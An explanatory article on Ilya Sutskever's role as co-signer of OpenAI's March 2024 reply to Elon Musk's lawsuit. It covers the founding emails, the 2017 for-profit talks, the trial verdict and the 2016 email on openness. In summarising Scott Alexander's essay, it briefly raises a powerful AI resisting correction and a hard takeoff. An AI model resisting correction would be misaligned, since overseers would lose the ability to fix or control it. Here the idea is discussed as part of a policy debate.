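# Ilya Sutskever as co-signer of OpenAI's March 2024 post "OpenAI and Elon Musk"

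## Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's published answer

Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, was still its chief scientist in March 2024. On March 5, the company published a post on its website titled "OpenAI and Elon Musk", signed by Sutskever and four other founders. The post responded to a lawsuit that Musk, also a founder, had filed against OpenAI five days earlier, and it relied heavily on private emails Musk had written to his colleagues. Sutskever's signature was unexpected because about four months earlier, as a member of OpenAI's board, he had voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, who also signed the post.

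OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with eleven founders. Much of the detail here comes from Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened the lawsuit. It gives one side's account, though much of it rests on dated emails and public filings. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that if someone was going to build advanced AI, it had better not be Google. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology on the world's behalf. The founders incorporated OpenAI in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and announced it three days later, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, wavered over joining as chief scientist, and by Musk's account a phone call from Musk on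 the day of the announcement persuaded him.

Musk stepped down in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that the nonprofit would control and that could take money from investors. Microsoft put $13 billion into it between 2019 and 2023.

### What Musk alleged

Musk filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 29 February 2024. He named Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI companies as defendants, plus a hundred placeholder "Does" whom he might identify later. He did not name Sutskever or Microsoft, although much of his complaint concerned Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. He brought five claims: breach of contract, promissory estoppel (a claim that the plaintiff was harmed by relying on a promise), breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition, and a demand for an accounting.

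All of this depended on what Musk called the Founding Agreement. He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed that the laboratory would be a nonprofit building artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They had also agreed, he alleged, to make the laboratory's technology open-source, free for anyone to inspect and use, and to withhold parts of it only for safety reasons.

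Musk based this claim on several documents rather than one signed contract. They included a June 2015 email exchange, in which Altman set out a plan and Musk replied "Agree on all", and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. The certificate supports his argument about nonprofit status more than his argument about openness. In it, the founders "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to its charitable purposes, but they promised only that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and "when applicable" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion.

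Musk dated the breach to 2023. In March of that year, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful language model, and kept its design secret, which Musk alleged was mainly for commercial reasons. He also argued that GPT-4 was already AGI. This mattered because Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached it. The argument was weak, because Musk's best evidence came from Microsoft's own researchers, who had called GPT-4 an early and "still incomplete" version of such a system.

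Musk's complaint alleged that Altman and Brockman, the two individual defendants, used Microsoft's leverage in November 2023 to force most of the directors, including Sutskever, off OpenAI's board. Five days after Musk filed the complaint, Sutskever co-signed "OpenAI and Elon Musk" with both of them.

### The March 2024 post

OpenAI's lawyers replied in court within two weeks, calling the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). The company had already answered publicly in its March 2024 post, which opened by saying that OpenAI would move to dismiss all of Musk's claims (OpenAI, 2024). The post then gave OpenAI's own account of its founding and made three claims of its own.

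The founders wrote that AGI had turned out to need far more money than they had expected. By early 2017 they had concluded that it would take vast amounts of computing power, at a cost of billions of dollars a year, and they did not believe a nonprofit could raise that much. By their count, Musk had given the nonprofit under $45 million by the time of the post, and other donors had given it over $90 million. (Musk claimed in his complaint to have given over $44 million, so on his own contribution the two sides roughly agreed. Reporters at the later trial put it at $38 million.)

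"OpenAI and Elon Musk" next states that Musk had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit entity, and that the talks failed because he wanted control of it or wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla. If true, this claim does the most damage to the state suit, because Musk can hardly complain that the others had promised never to have a for-profit company after he helped plan one.

Finally, they wrote that the mission had never meant open-sourcing AGI, and that Musk knew it. Musk and OpenAI were closer on this than either acknowledged, because Musk's version of the Founding Agreement had an exception for safety. They disagreed about whether OpenAI had kept GPT-4 secret for safety or for money, and an email from 2016 could not settle that.

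OpenAI attached four numbered email exhibits. A GitHub user, sdan (2024), copied out their text the next day.

| Exhibit | Date | Sender and recipients | What OpenAI used it for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22 November 2015 | Musk to Brockman, copied to Altman | Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding |
| 2 | 1 February 2018 | Musk to Sutskever and Brockman, forwarding someone else's email | Musk thought only Tesla could fund a rival to Google |
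| 3 | 26 December 2018 | Musk to Sutskever and Brockman, copied to Altman and a hidden recipient | Musk told them they needed billions a year |
| 4 | 2 January 2016 | Musk to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, forwarding a critic's email; then Sutskever's answer to Musk, Altman and Brockman | Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI |

Sutskever wrote or received emails in three of the four exchanges. He is the only one of the five signatories who wrote any of the emails. Musk and two people whose names OpenAI hid wrote the rest. Although Sutskever co-signed the post, it refers to him in the third person, as "Ilya", when quoting him.

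The exhibits have some important gaps. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI publishes Elon Musk's emails. 'We're sad that it's come to this'* (2024), a CNN report, noted that OpenAI had redacted parts of the emails. Besides addresses, the company blacked out the identity of the person who proposed Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow", the identity of the critic in exhibit 4, and longer passages in exhibits 2 and 3. It also chose which emails to publish. The founders dated the decision to create a for-profit entity, and Musk's demand for majority equity and the post of chief executive, to late 2017, but none of the published emails are from between January 2016 and February 2018. Readers in March 2024 therefore had only the founders' word for these events, the most important part of their account.

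Reporters read the emails with different degrees of confidence. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, accepted that OpenAI had shown Musk supported the for-profit plan. CNN's reporters wrote only that the emails "appear to show" him accepting that OpenAI had to make a lot of money.

The post also leaves out much of what Musk had alleged. The founders did not mention Microsoft, respond to the argument that GPT-4 was AGI, or discuss the certificate of incorporation or the upheaval on the board in November 2023. They described at some length how people were using OpenAI's tools, from farmers in Kenya and India to a hospital group in Rhode Island, as evidence that a company could serve the mission by making products widely available. This responds to the charge that OpenAI had abandoned the public, but it does not address who profits.

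Near the end, the founders wrote in personal terms that they were sad to be in dispute with "someone who inspired us to aim higher, then told us we would fail", and who had then started a competitor and sued them once they were making progress without him. On 11 March OpenAI added an update saying it was asking the court to assign the lawsuit to dedicated case management, because the case involved AI technology and the claims went back almost a decade.

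### The five names

OpenAI listed the authors below the text as Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman, Sam Altman and Wojciech Zaremba, followed by "OpenAI" itself. The names are in alphabetical order by first name, so Sutskever's place near the top does not indicate his role in the post. The company gave no job titles and did not say who had drafted what. Altman was chief executive and Brockman was president, according to PBS NewsHour's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2024), published that week. Sutskever was chief scientist, at least by title. Schulman and Zaremba were researchers who had been at OpenAI from the start.

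These five were the only founders still at OpenAI. Musk had left in 2018. Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Durk Kingma and Pamela Vagata had also left years before. Andrej Karpathy, who had left for Tesla in 2017 and returned in 2023, left again in February 2024, weeks before the post appeared.

All five founders still at OpenAI signed the post, so Sutskever's signature is limited evidence of his own views. If only some of them had signed, each signature would look like a choice. Since they all did, the most likely rule is that every founder still on the staff was included. Leaving one out would also have raised an obvious question about the missing name, so OpenAI had good reason to include Sutskever whatever he thought of the contents.

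### From the state suit to the verdict

Musk withdrew the state suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. On 5 August he filed a federal case, Musk v. Altman, in the Northern District of California, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gradually narrowed the case. In August 2025 she dismissed three more of Musk's claims, two of them for civil racketeering, and allowed OpenAI to pursue counterclaims that Musk had harassed the company and made a "sham bid" to buy it, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

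Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and three weeks of testimony followed. By the end, two claims remained against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. Musk alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had diverted assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had kept gains that were not fairly theirs. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. The contract claim that had led the state suit was no longer before the jury.

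According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a loss could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They did not get beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

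That question concerned the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The period generally starts when a plaintiff knows, or ought to know, about the harm. One of Musk's claims had a two-year deadline and another had three years, but sources disagree on which was which. The Ringer (2026) gives two years for the charitable trust claim, while Michigan Public gives three. Counting back from August 2024, the three-year claim was too late if Musk knew, or ought to have known, about the harm before August 2021, and the two-year claim was too late if he did before August 2022.

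Musk's complaint in the state suit made it hard for him to show that he had sued in time. It described the announcement of OpenAI's for-profit arm in March 2019, Musk's message afterwards asking Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it, and the exclusive licence to Microsoft in September 2020. Musk maintained that the real breach came in 2023. The jurors concluded that he had known enough to sue years earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

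None of this establishes whose account of the founding was right. Jurors could find that Musk sued too late whether they believed that Altman and Brockman had broken a solemn promise in 2019 or that nobody had ever made one. The jury did not decide whether Musk's donations came with no strings attached, as OpenAI argued in closing, which would have defeated the charitable trust claim on its merits. Nor did it decide two other questions that Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* identified: whether Microsoft had aided a breach, and whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him.

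Both sides overstated the verdict. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters it confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, a question the jurors had not considered. Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality", a fair description of its scope. But he also wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which the jurors had not found.

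The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The American Bazaar. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, and what Musk knew in 2021 is a question of fact. It is unclear whether he has since filed the appeal, or what became of OpenAI's counterclaims.

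## The emails on funding and a for-profit arm

The emails released since March 2024 support much of what the founders wrote about money and control. They also include a September 2017 exchange the founders left out, in which Musk told the others to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or leave, and they answered that they would keep it a nonprofit. The fullest collection, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, combines the messages OpenAI published with those from court documents in the federal case.

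### The $1 billion pledge

On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's launch announcement. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he added. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." Sutskever was not on the email and did not commit to joining until 11 December.

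When the founders quoted this in the text of their post, they replaced "This is real" with an ellipsis. The cut was odd because the sentence helps them. Without it, Musk could seem to have been proposing a number for show.

The donations OpenAI reported in the post fell far short of the pledge. Musk's came to at most 4.5% of it, and everyone's together to roughly 13.5%. In a motion filed before the trial, OpenAI (2025) gave a similar total from its tax filings, about $133.2 million between 2016 and 2020. Musk claimed in his complaint that he gave more than $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017 and about $3.5 million in each of the next two years. The lower figure of $38 million that reporters gave at the trial came from Musk's own testimony, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He had put the figure at $100 million in 2023,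 and it is unclear why it fell.

The shortfall was less serious than it looks, because the launch announcement attributed the $1 billion to all the donors together and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. But Musk had privately promised to cover whatever the others did not, which would have been around $900 million by the post's figures. He testified that he began losing trust in the team around 2017, and that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas.

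### Sutskever's change of mind about computing power

The founders wrote that in early 2017 they realised AGI would take vast amounts of computing power. Sutskever's emails are the best way to check this account, because he was the one explaining OpenAI's technical needs to Musk.

In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts". Sutskever replied that this was one of several unsolved problems. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas," he wrote. He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell yet. He thought big computing clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people.

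By 12 June 2017 he had reversed that order. "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly," he told Musk and Brockman. Previously, a laboratory with a large cluster could run more experiments at once but could not run a single big one any faster, so a university group could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of processors, which let them run experiments a hundred times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and even the simplified one-against-one version used more than a thousand processor cores per experiment. He wanted ten times as many GPUs, the graphics chips used to train AI systems, within two months.

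On 12 July he sent Musk a plan to expand OpenAI from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he said he had reason to believe "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He thought key ideas were still missing, but he expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had fast enough machines. He compared the situation to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

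Sutskever did change his mind in writing, years before anyone sued. The founders were less precise about the date and the amounts. The argument first appears in the released emails in June 2017, not early 2017. The hardware Sutskever wanted for the first year would have cost less than Musk alone gave in 2017, by Musk's count, and $10 billion was a ceiling on total hardware costs. The founders wrote of needing "billions of dollars per year", which is closer to what Musk wrote in December 2018 than to anything in Sutskever's 2017 emails. Donors could have paid for the next step but were unlikely to keep up with exponential growth after that.

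### The talks on a for-profit, July to September 2017

The day after Sutskever sent his plan, Brockman met Musk and texted a summary to Shivon Zilis, Musk's adviser and go-between with OpenAI. Musk had told him that a nonprofit was the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later, Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" as a coming task in an update to Musk. On 21 July, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's AI ambitions as "another reason to change course", and Brockman proposed a for-profit starting in 2018.

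These messages confirm that Musk was open to a for-profit. They also correct the date the founders gave in March 2024 for the joint decision to create one. The founders put it in "late 2017", after the talks had collapsed. OpenAI (2024) changed this to the summer of 2017 in a second post that December.

On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat top human players at one-on-one Dota, and that night Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step. Six weeks of bargaining followed. At the trial, Brockman described an August meeting where Musk became angry that the others would not accept his terms on control and equity, stood up and stormed around the table. Brockman feared Musk would hit him, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

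Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis their worries in late August. She reported to Musk that they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. She thought they would accept Musk having near-full control for the first two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Musk replied, "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

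Musk kept negotiating anyway. By early September he wanted 50–60% of the shares, according to texts between Brockman and Zilis. On 13 September he emailed Sutskever a plan for the board in which he would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because he expected the board to grow to 12 or even 16 members. With 16 members, he would have about a quarter of the influence, which he called his minimum.

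In its December 2024 commentary, OpenAI quoted the words about initial control but left out those about how quickly it would change, though it printed the whole email underneath. Musk made the omitted point at the trial, testifying that his majority stake would soon have shrunk as other investors came in.

But the details of his plan weaken that defence. Musk proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. With four appointees on a board of seven, he could have blocked every newcomer and kept his majority indefinitely. Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. Altman also said that when the others asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk answered that maybe he should pass control to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

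Musk had his wealth manager register a company, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., on 15 September. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the founders usually called a "B-corp". Sutskever was helping to design the for-profit, and his main concern was what would bind it to the mission. According to notes of a call shortly before the registration, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he was wary of keeping the nonprofit and adding an ordinary company that would not be "beholden" to the mission, and preferred a new entity that would be. Musk agreed, but wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form".

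### The "Honest Thoughts" email

On 20 September, five days after Musk registered the company, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. Sutskever and Brockman had been about to commit to the deal, but they now admitted that they had kept quiet about serious concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had assured them he did not want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while telling them he hated being one. They expected him to find reasons to keep control as the company got closer to AGI. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it made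 no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead.

The part addressed to Altman was shorter and in some ways more personal. They praised his judgement on hard questions and credited him with standing up to Musk when they had not. But they wrote that they had not been able to trust him fully because "we don't understand your cost function", a machine-learning term they used for what he was really trying to achieve. They said they could not see why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

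They also criticized themselves, admitting that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions and that this was why they had not pressed Musk on control. This gives some support to Musk's testimony that the others wanted a for-profit in which they held as many shares as possible. But in the same email they offered to give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable" to work with him, which people mainly seeking shares would be unlikely to do.

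This email was the founders' best evidence for their claim that they turned Musk down because nobody should have absolute control of OpenAI, but they did not publish it in March 2024 and gave no reason. They may have left it out because the passage about Altman would have been awkward to print four months after Sutskever voted to remove him, but this is a guess. OpenAI published the whole email in December 2024, though its commentary quoted only from the part addressed to Musk.

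### Back to the nonprofit

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would withhold funding until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for their start-up. Within the hour he added that his earlier terms were no longer on offer. The next morning Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

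On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee not to leave to do something else. Altman was content with the nonprofit, but he told her that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and had found their messages "childish at times".

Musk had quoted his ultimatum and Altman's reply in the state suit, so the founders had access to both when they wrote their answer. They left both out and wrote only that Musk withheld funding "in the middle of these discussions", though he announced this as he ended the discussions. Musk was also selective in his complaint, where he attributed the for-profit idea to "Mr. Brockman and others" and did not mention the majority stake he had wanted or the company he had registered.

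The September 2017 messages are the best evidence for Musk's claim that the others assured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, but they fall short of a binding promise. Brockman testified that Musk set three conditions for donating again: the others had to stay for two years, agree not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they later left, and give him two more board seats. The others did not agree, and the quarterly donations did not resume. Brockman also denied ever promising Musk that OpenAI would not create a for-profit subsidiary.

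Brockman's private journal makes his position harder to defend. On 6 November 2017, after breakfast with Sutskever, he wrote that they had concluded "we truly want the b-corp". He did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him", and thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without him. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited the line about a lie and Zilis's email of 22 September when she refused in January 2026 to throw out Musk's fraud claim. That claim was no longer before the jurors when they found that Musk had sued too late.

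OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts from the journal. It argued that Brockman was working out what he could honestly tell Musk, and that he and Sutskever refused Musk's conditions because accepting them would have been deceptive. This is a fair reading of the line about a lie, but it is less convincing for the line about not having been honest. Zilis had told Musk six weeks earlier that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and none of the released messages shows them telling him that they still preferred a for-profit. OpenAI maintains that they told him and his staff.

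Sutskever seems less set on a for-profit than Brockman in these notes. He had "some pref for b-corp" but could be "made happy in the non-profit world". Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also recorded that Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong to push Musk out and that they should try to make the nonprofit work.

On 31 January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, copying in Sutskever and Altman, that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" because its duty was to humanity. Musk can reasonably point to this as reassurance, but Brockman did not promise that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. In the same email he told Musk that people had a "very large appetite for investments" and that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure.

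Altman testified that OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. The shortfall supports the founders' claim that donations could not pay for AGI, but it was not a clean test because Musk had stopped donating. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had been supplying 70% of the cash.

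### Tesla and "billions per year"

On 31 January 2018, Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could see two ways out, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", perhaps both at once. The first would need far more donations and a stronger board. OpenAI's December 2024 commentary, which printed the email, gives a more one-sided account, in which Musk warned that OpenAI would certainly fail "unless we merged into Tesla". Musk also refused to support a proposed initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have raised money by selling a new cryptocurrency.

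Musk settled on Tesla the next day, when he forwarded Sutskever and Brockman the "cash cow" email that the founders quoted in March 2024 without naming its writer. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founder who had moved to Tesla the year before, wrote it after Musk asked him what made sense. Karpathy said that OpenAI was burning cash, could not compete with Google on its current funding, and might even be helping Google for free by publishing its research. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. OpenAI's researchers would speed up Tesla's work on self-driving cars, and the extra revenue would pay for AI research. Musk called this "exactly right" and wrote that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google, though even then the chance was small.

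The founders did not mention in their text that Karpathy had also considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. He thought this would attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would distract from research and investors might push the company in the wrong directions. Musk later made much the same complaint about Microsoft. But in 2018 his preferred solution was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, a car company with its own shareholders, so it is difficult to believe that he objected to profit as such. Sutskever and Brockman had already warned in "Honest Thoughts" that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission, and in November Sutskever had not wanted OpenAI to be "locked into" Tesla.

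Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI announced that he would "continue to donate and advise". In March 2024 the founders wrote that he left "saying that our probability of success was 0". He may have told them that in person, but the only such estimate in the released emails is from ten months after he left. On 26 December 2018 he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%", unless there was "a dramatic change in execution and resources". He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He ended by saying he hoped he was wrong. Altman testified that the email was "burned into my memory". The American Bazaar reported that Musk had given OpenAI no chance "without him", but in the email he made its chances depend on money and execution.

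This email supports the founders' claim that Musk knew OpenAI needed billions. Musk did not mention a for-profit, but he already knew one was planned. In March and April 2018, Zilis had told him that Altman planned to offer investors a capped return, in the end through a subsidiary, and the released emails contain no objection from Musk. According to Local News Matters, he testified that capped investments in a nonprofit's subsidiary were consistent with a charitable mission unless the caps were so high that they were meaningless. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that he objected to "stealing the charity", by which he meant letting the for-profit arm overshadow the nonprofit and enrich the people running it.

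In his state suit, Musk accepted that OpenAI had set up its first for-profit companies to fund the nonprofit's mission. His charge was that by 2023 the for-profit arm was running the nonprofit. The founders largely proved that Musk had once wanted a for-profit arm, but that did not answer this charge.

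## The email on openness

Sutskever wrote only one of the messages OpenAI published in March 2024. The founders used it to show that Musk had never expected OpenAI to open-source AGI. The exchange took about an hour on the morning of 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch.

The exchange began with an email to Musk whose sender's name OpenAI blacked out. An unredacted copy from the federal case, printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), shows that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote it. Hassabis congratulated Musk on landing a rocket, then turned to the interviews in which Musk and Altman had been praising open-source AI. He warned that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make AI more dangerous, linked to an essay, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis was a competitor, and on the day OpenAI launched, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind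 was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers". But the argument Hassabis passed on was someone else's, and it doesn't depend on his motives.

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman at 8:18 Pacific time. Sutskever answered at 9:06. Musk replied "Yup" at 9:11.

### The argument

The essay was *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which Scott Alexander had posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after OpenAI's launch. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a head start. If he publishes what they learn, Dr. Amoral can copy it, skip the testing and finish first.

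Alexander accepted that if AI improves slowly and people can easily control it, sharing the technology stops any one company from gaining too much power. But he doubted both conditions. He worried about a hard takeoff, in which an AI system goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He also worried that a powerful AI might not do what its makers meant and might resist being corrected.

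Sutskever compressed this into one sentence and drew a conclusion for OpenAI. With the steps written out, his argument is:

1. AI may go through a hard takeoff.
2. A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one.
3. Someone unscrupulous may have an overwhelming amount of hardware.
4. That person lacks the science, and OpenAI would supply it by publishing everything.
5. So publishing everything would make it easy for that person to build an unsafe AI, which would then go through a hard takeoff.
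6. So OpenAI should share less as it gets closer to building AI.

He made the first two steps conditional ("if a hard takeoff occurs") and left the fourth unstated. He never wrote how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, but he stated his conclusion unconditionally. The conclusion follows only if he thought a hard takeoff was likely enough to plan for.

The argument depends mostly on that first step. In a slow takeoff, many groups would have AI systems of similar strength and could respond to a dangerous one. This was OpenAI's public position. In an interview that Alexander quoted, Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would work to "stop the occasional bad actors". A hard takeoff would defeat this plan, because the first unsafe system would pull far ahead before anyone could react. The argument also needs the second step, because without it a careless builder has no speed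 advantage.

The fourth step has held up worst. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Alexander wrote that he and other early critics had not known how much computing power would matter. They had pictured AI as algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained them to run a leading laboratory. The present situation worries him less because people who download a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can use the model but not improve on it. He is now neutral on whether companies should release weights. He expects governments to step in after the first serious harms, and thinks campaigning for a ban before then would waste political capital.

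Sutskever's version holds up better because he specified a bad actor with a lot of hardware. But that limits the danger to the few organisations that own such hardware, including Google, OpenAI's main competitor. Karpathy made the commercial version of this point in January 2018, when he warned about helping Google for free. He wrote that new algorithms were "inert without the scale to also make them scary", and Google had that scale. As hardware became more important, safety and competition both became reasons to keep the same secrets from the same companies, so it is hard to tell from OpenAI's conduct which reason it was acting on.

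There is also an argument that openness makes AI safer. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says open-source models have helped researchers study how AI systems work inside. But its author feared that attackers would outpace defenders in the long run, because human bodies will stay vulnerable to new weapons. This is a reason to publish less even without a hard takeoff, and Sutskever later moved towards that view.

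### What the founders cut

"OpenAI and Elon Musk" quotes Sutskever's email from his line about becoming less open through "it's totally OK to not share the science", where an ellipsis ends the quotation. The post omits the preceding sentence, on hard takeoff, and the closing remark, in brackets, that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

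The founders published both passages in the exhibit attached to the post, which contained Sutskever's full text, as sdan's copy shows. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted both on his blog the next day. But the shortened version spread further. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails*, for example, quoted only that version.

Without the passage on the hard takeoff, Musk appears to accept secrecy in general. In the full email, he accepts keeping dangerous research away from a reckless builder, which is close to the safety exception in his own version of the Founding Agreement. The full text therefore damages his suit less. It is also better for OpenAI, because it gives a reason for secrecy unrelated to money, so the founders weakened their own defence by cutting the passage.

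The remark about recruitment was more awkward for them. It shows that in 2016 Sutskever expected the policy to change but thought OpenAI should share everything for the time being, perhaps for years. It also gives a self-interested motive for openness, which OpenAI had presented to the public as a principle.

The founders' claim was about AGI, but Musk was suing over GPT-4, which OpenAI did not regard as AGI. To cover GPT-4, the founders needed Sutskever's words about getting closer. Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology's *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* that OpenAI had to be close enough to AGI to justify secrecy but far enough away to keep earning profits for Microsoft, whose licence did not cover AGI. These positions are consistent, because a system can be close to AGI without reaching it, but OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep saying that it was close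 and not there yet.

### What Musk had agreed to

A one-word reply sent within five minutes is weak evidence of what someone understood, but three other exchanges in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* make that evidence much stronger.

In June 2015 Altman proposed a plan that included "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk replied "Agree on all". One of Musk's main pieces of evidence for a promise of openness therefore left undecided which work would be open-sourced.

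On 20 November 2015 Altman suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected to other parts of the plan, including the tie to Y Combinator, but not to this.

The last exchange came on 21 March 2016, eleven weeks after Musk's "Yup". Brockman sent Musk a draft answer to a Wired fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", and that OpenAI would give away the benefits in every case. Musk replied "Sounds good" six hours later.

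So the founders were right that Musk knew OpenAI might keep some of its work secret. Sutskever had told him in 2016 that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and Musk had agreed. His later statements are hard to reconcile with these emails. In 2023 he tweeted that OpenAI "was created as an open source", according to Fortune (2023). At the trial he testified that he had come up with the name, "which means open source", Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported in The Verge.

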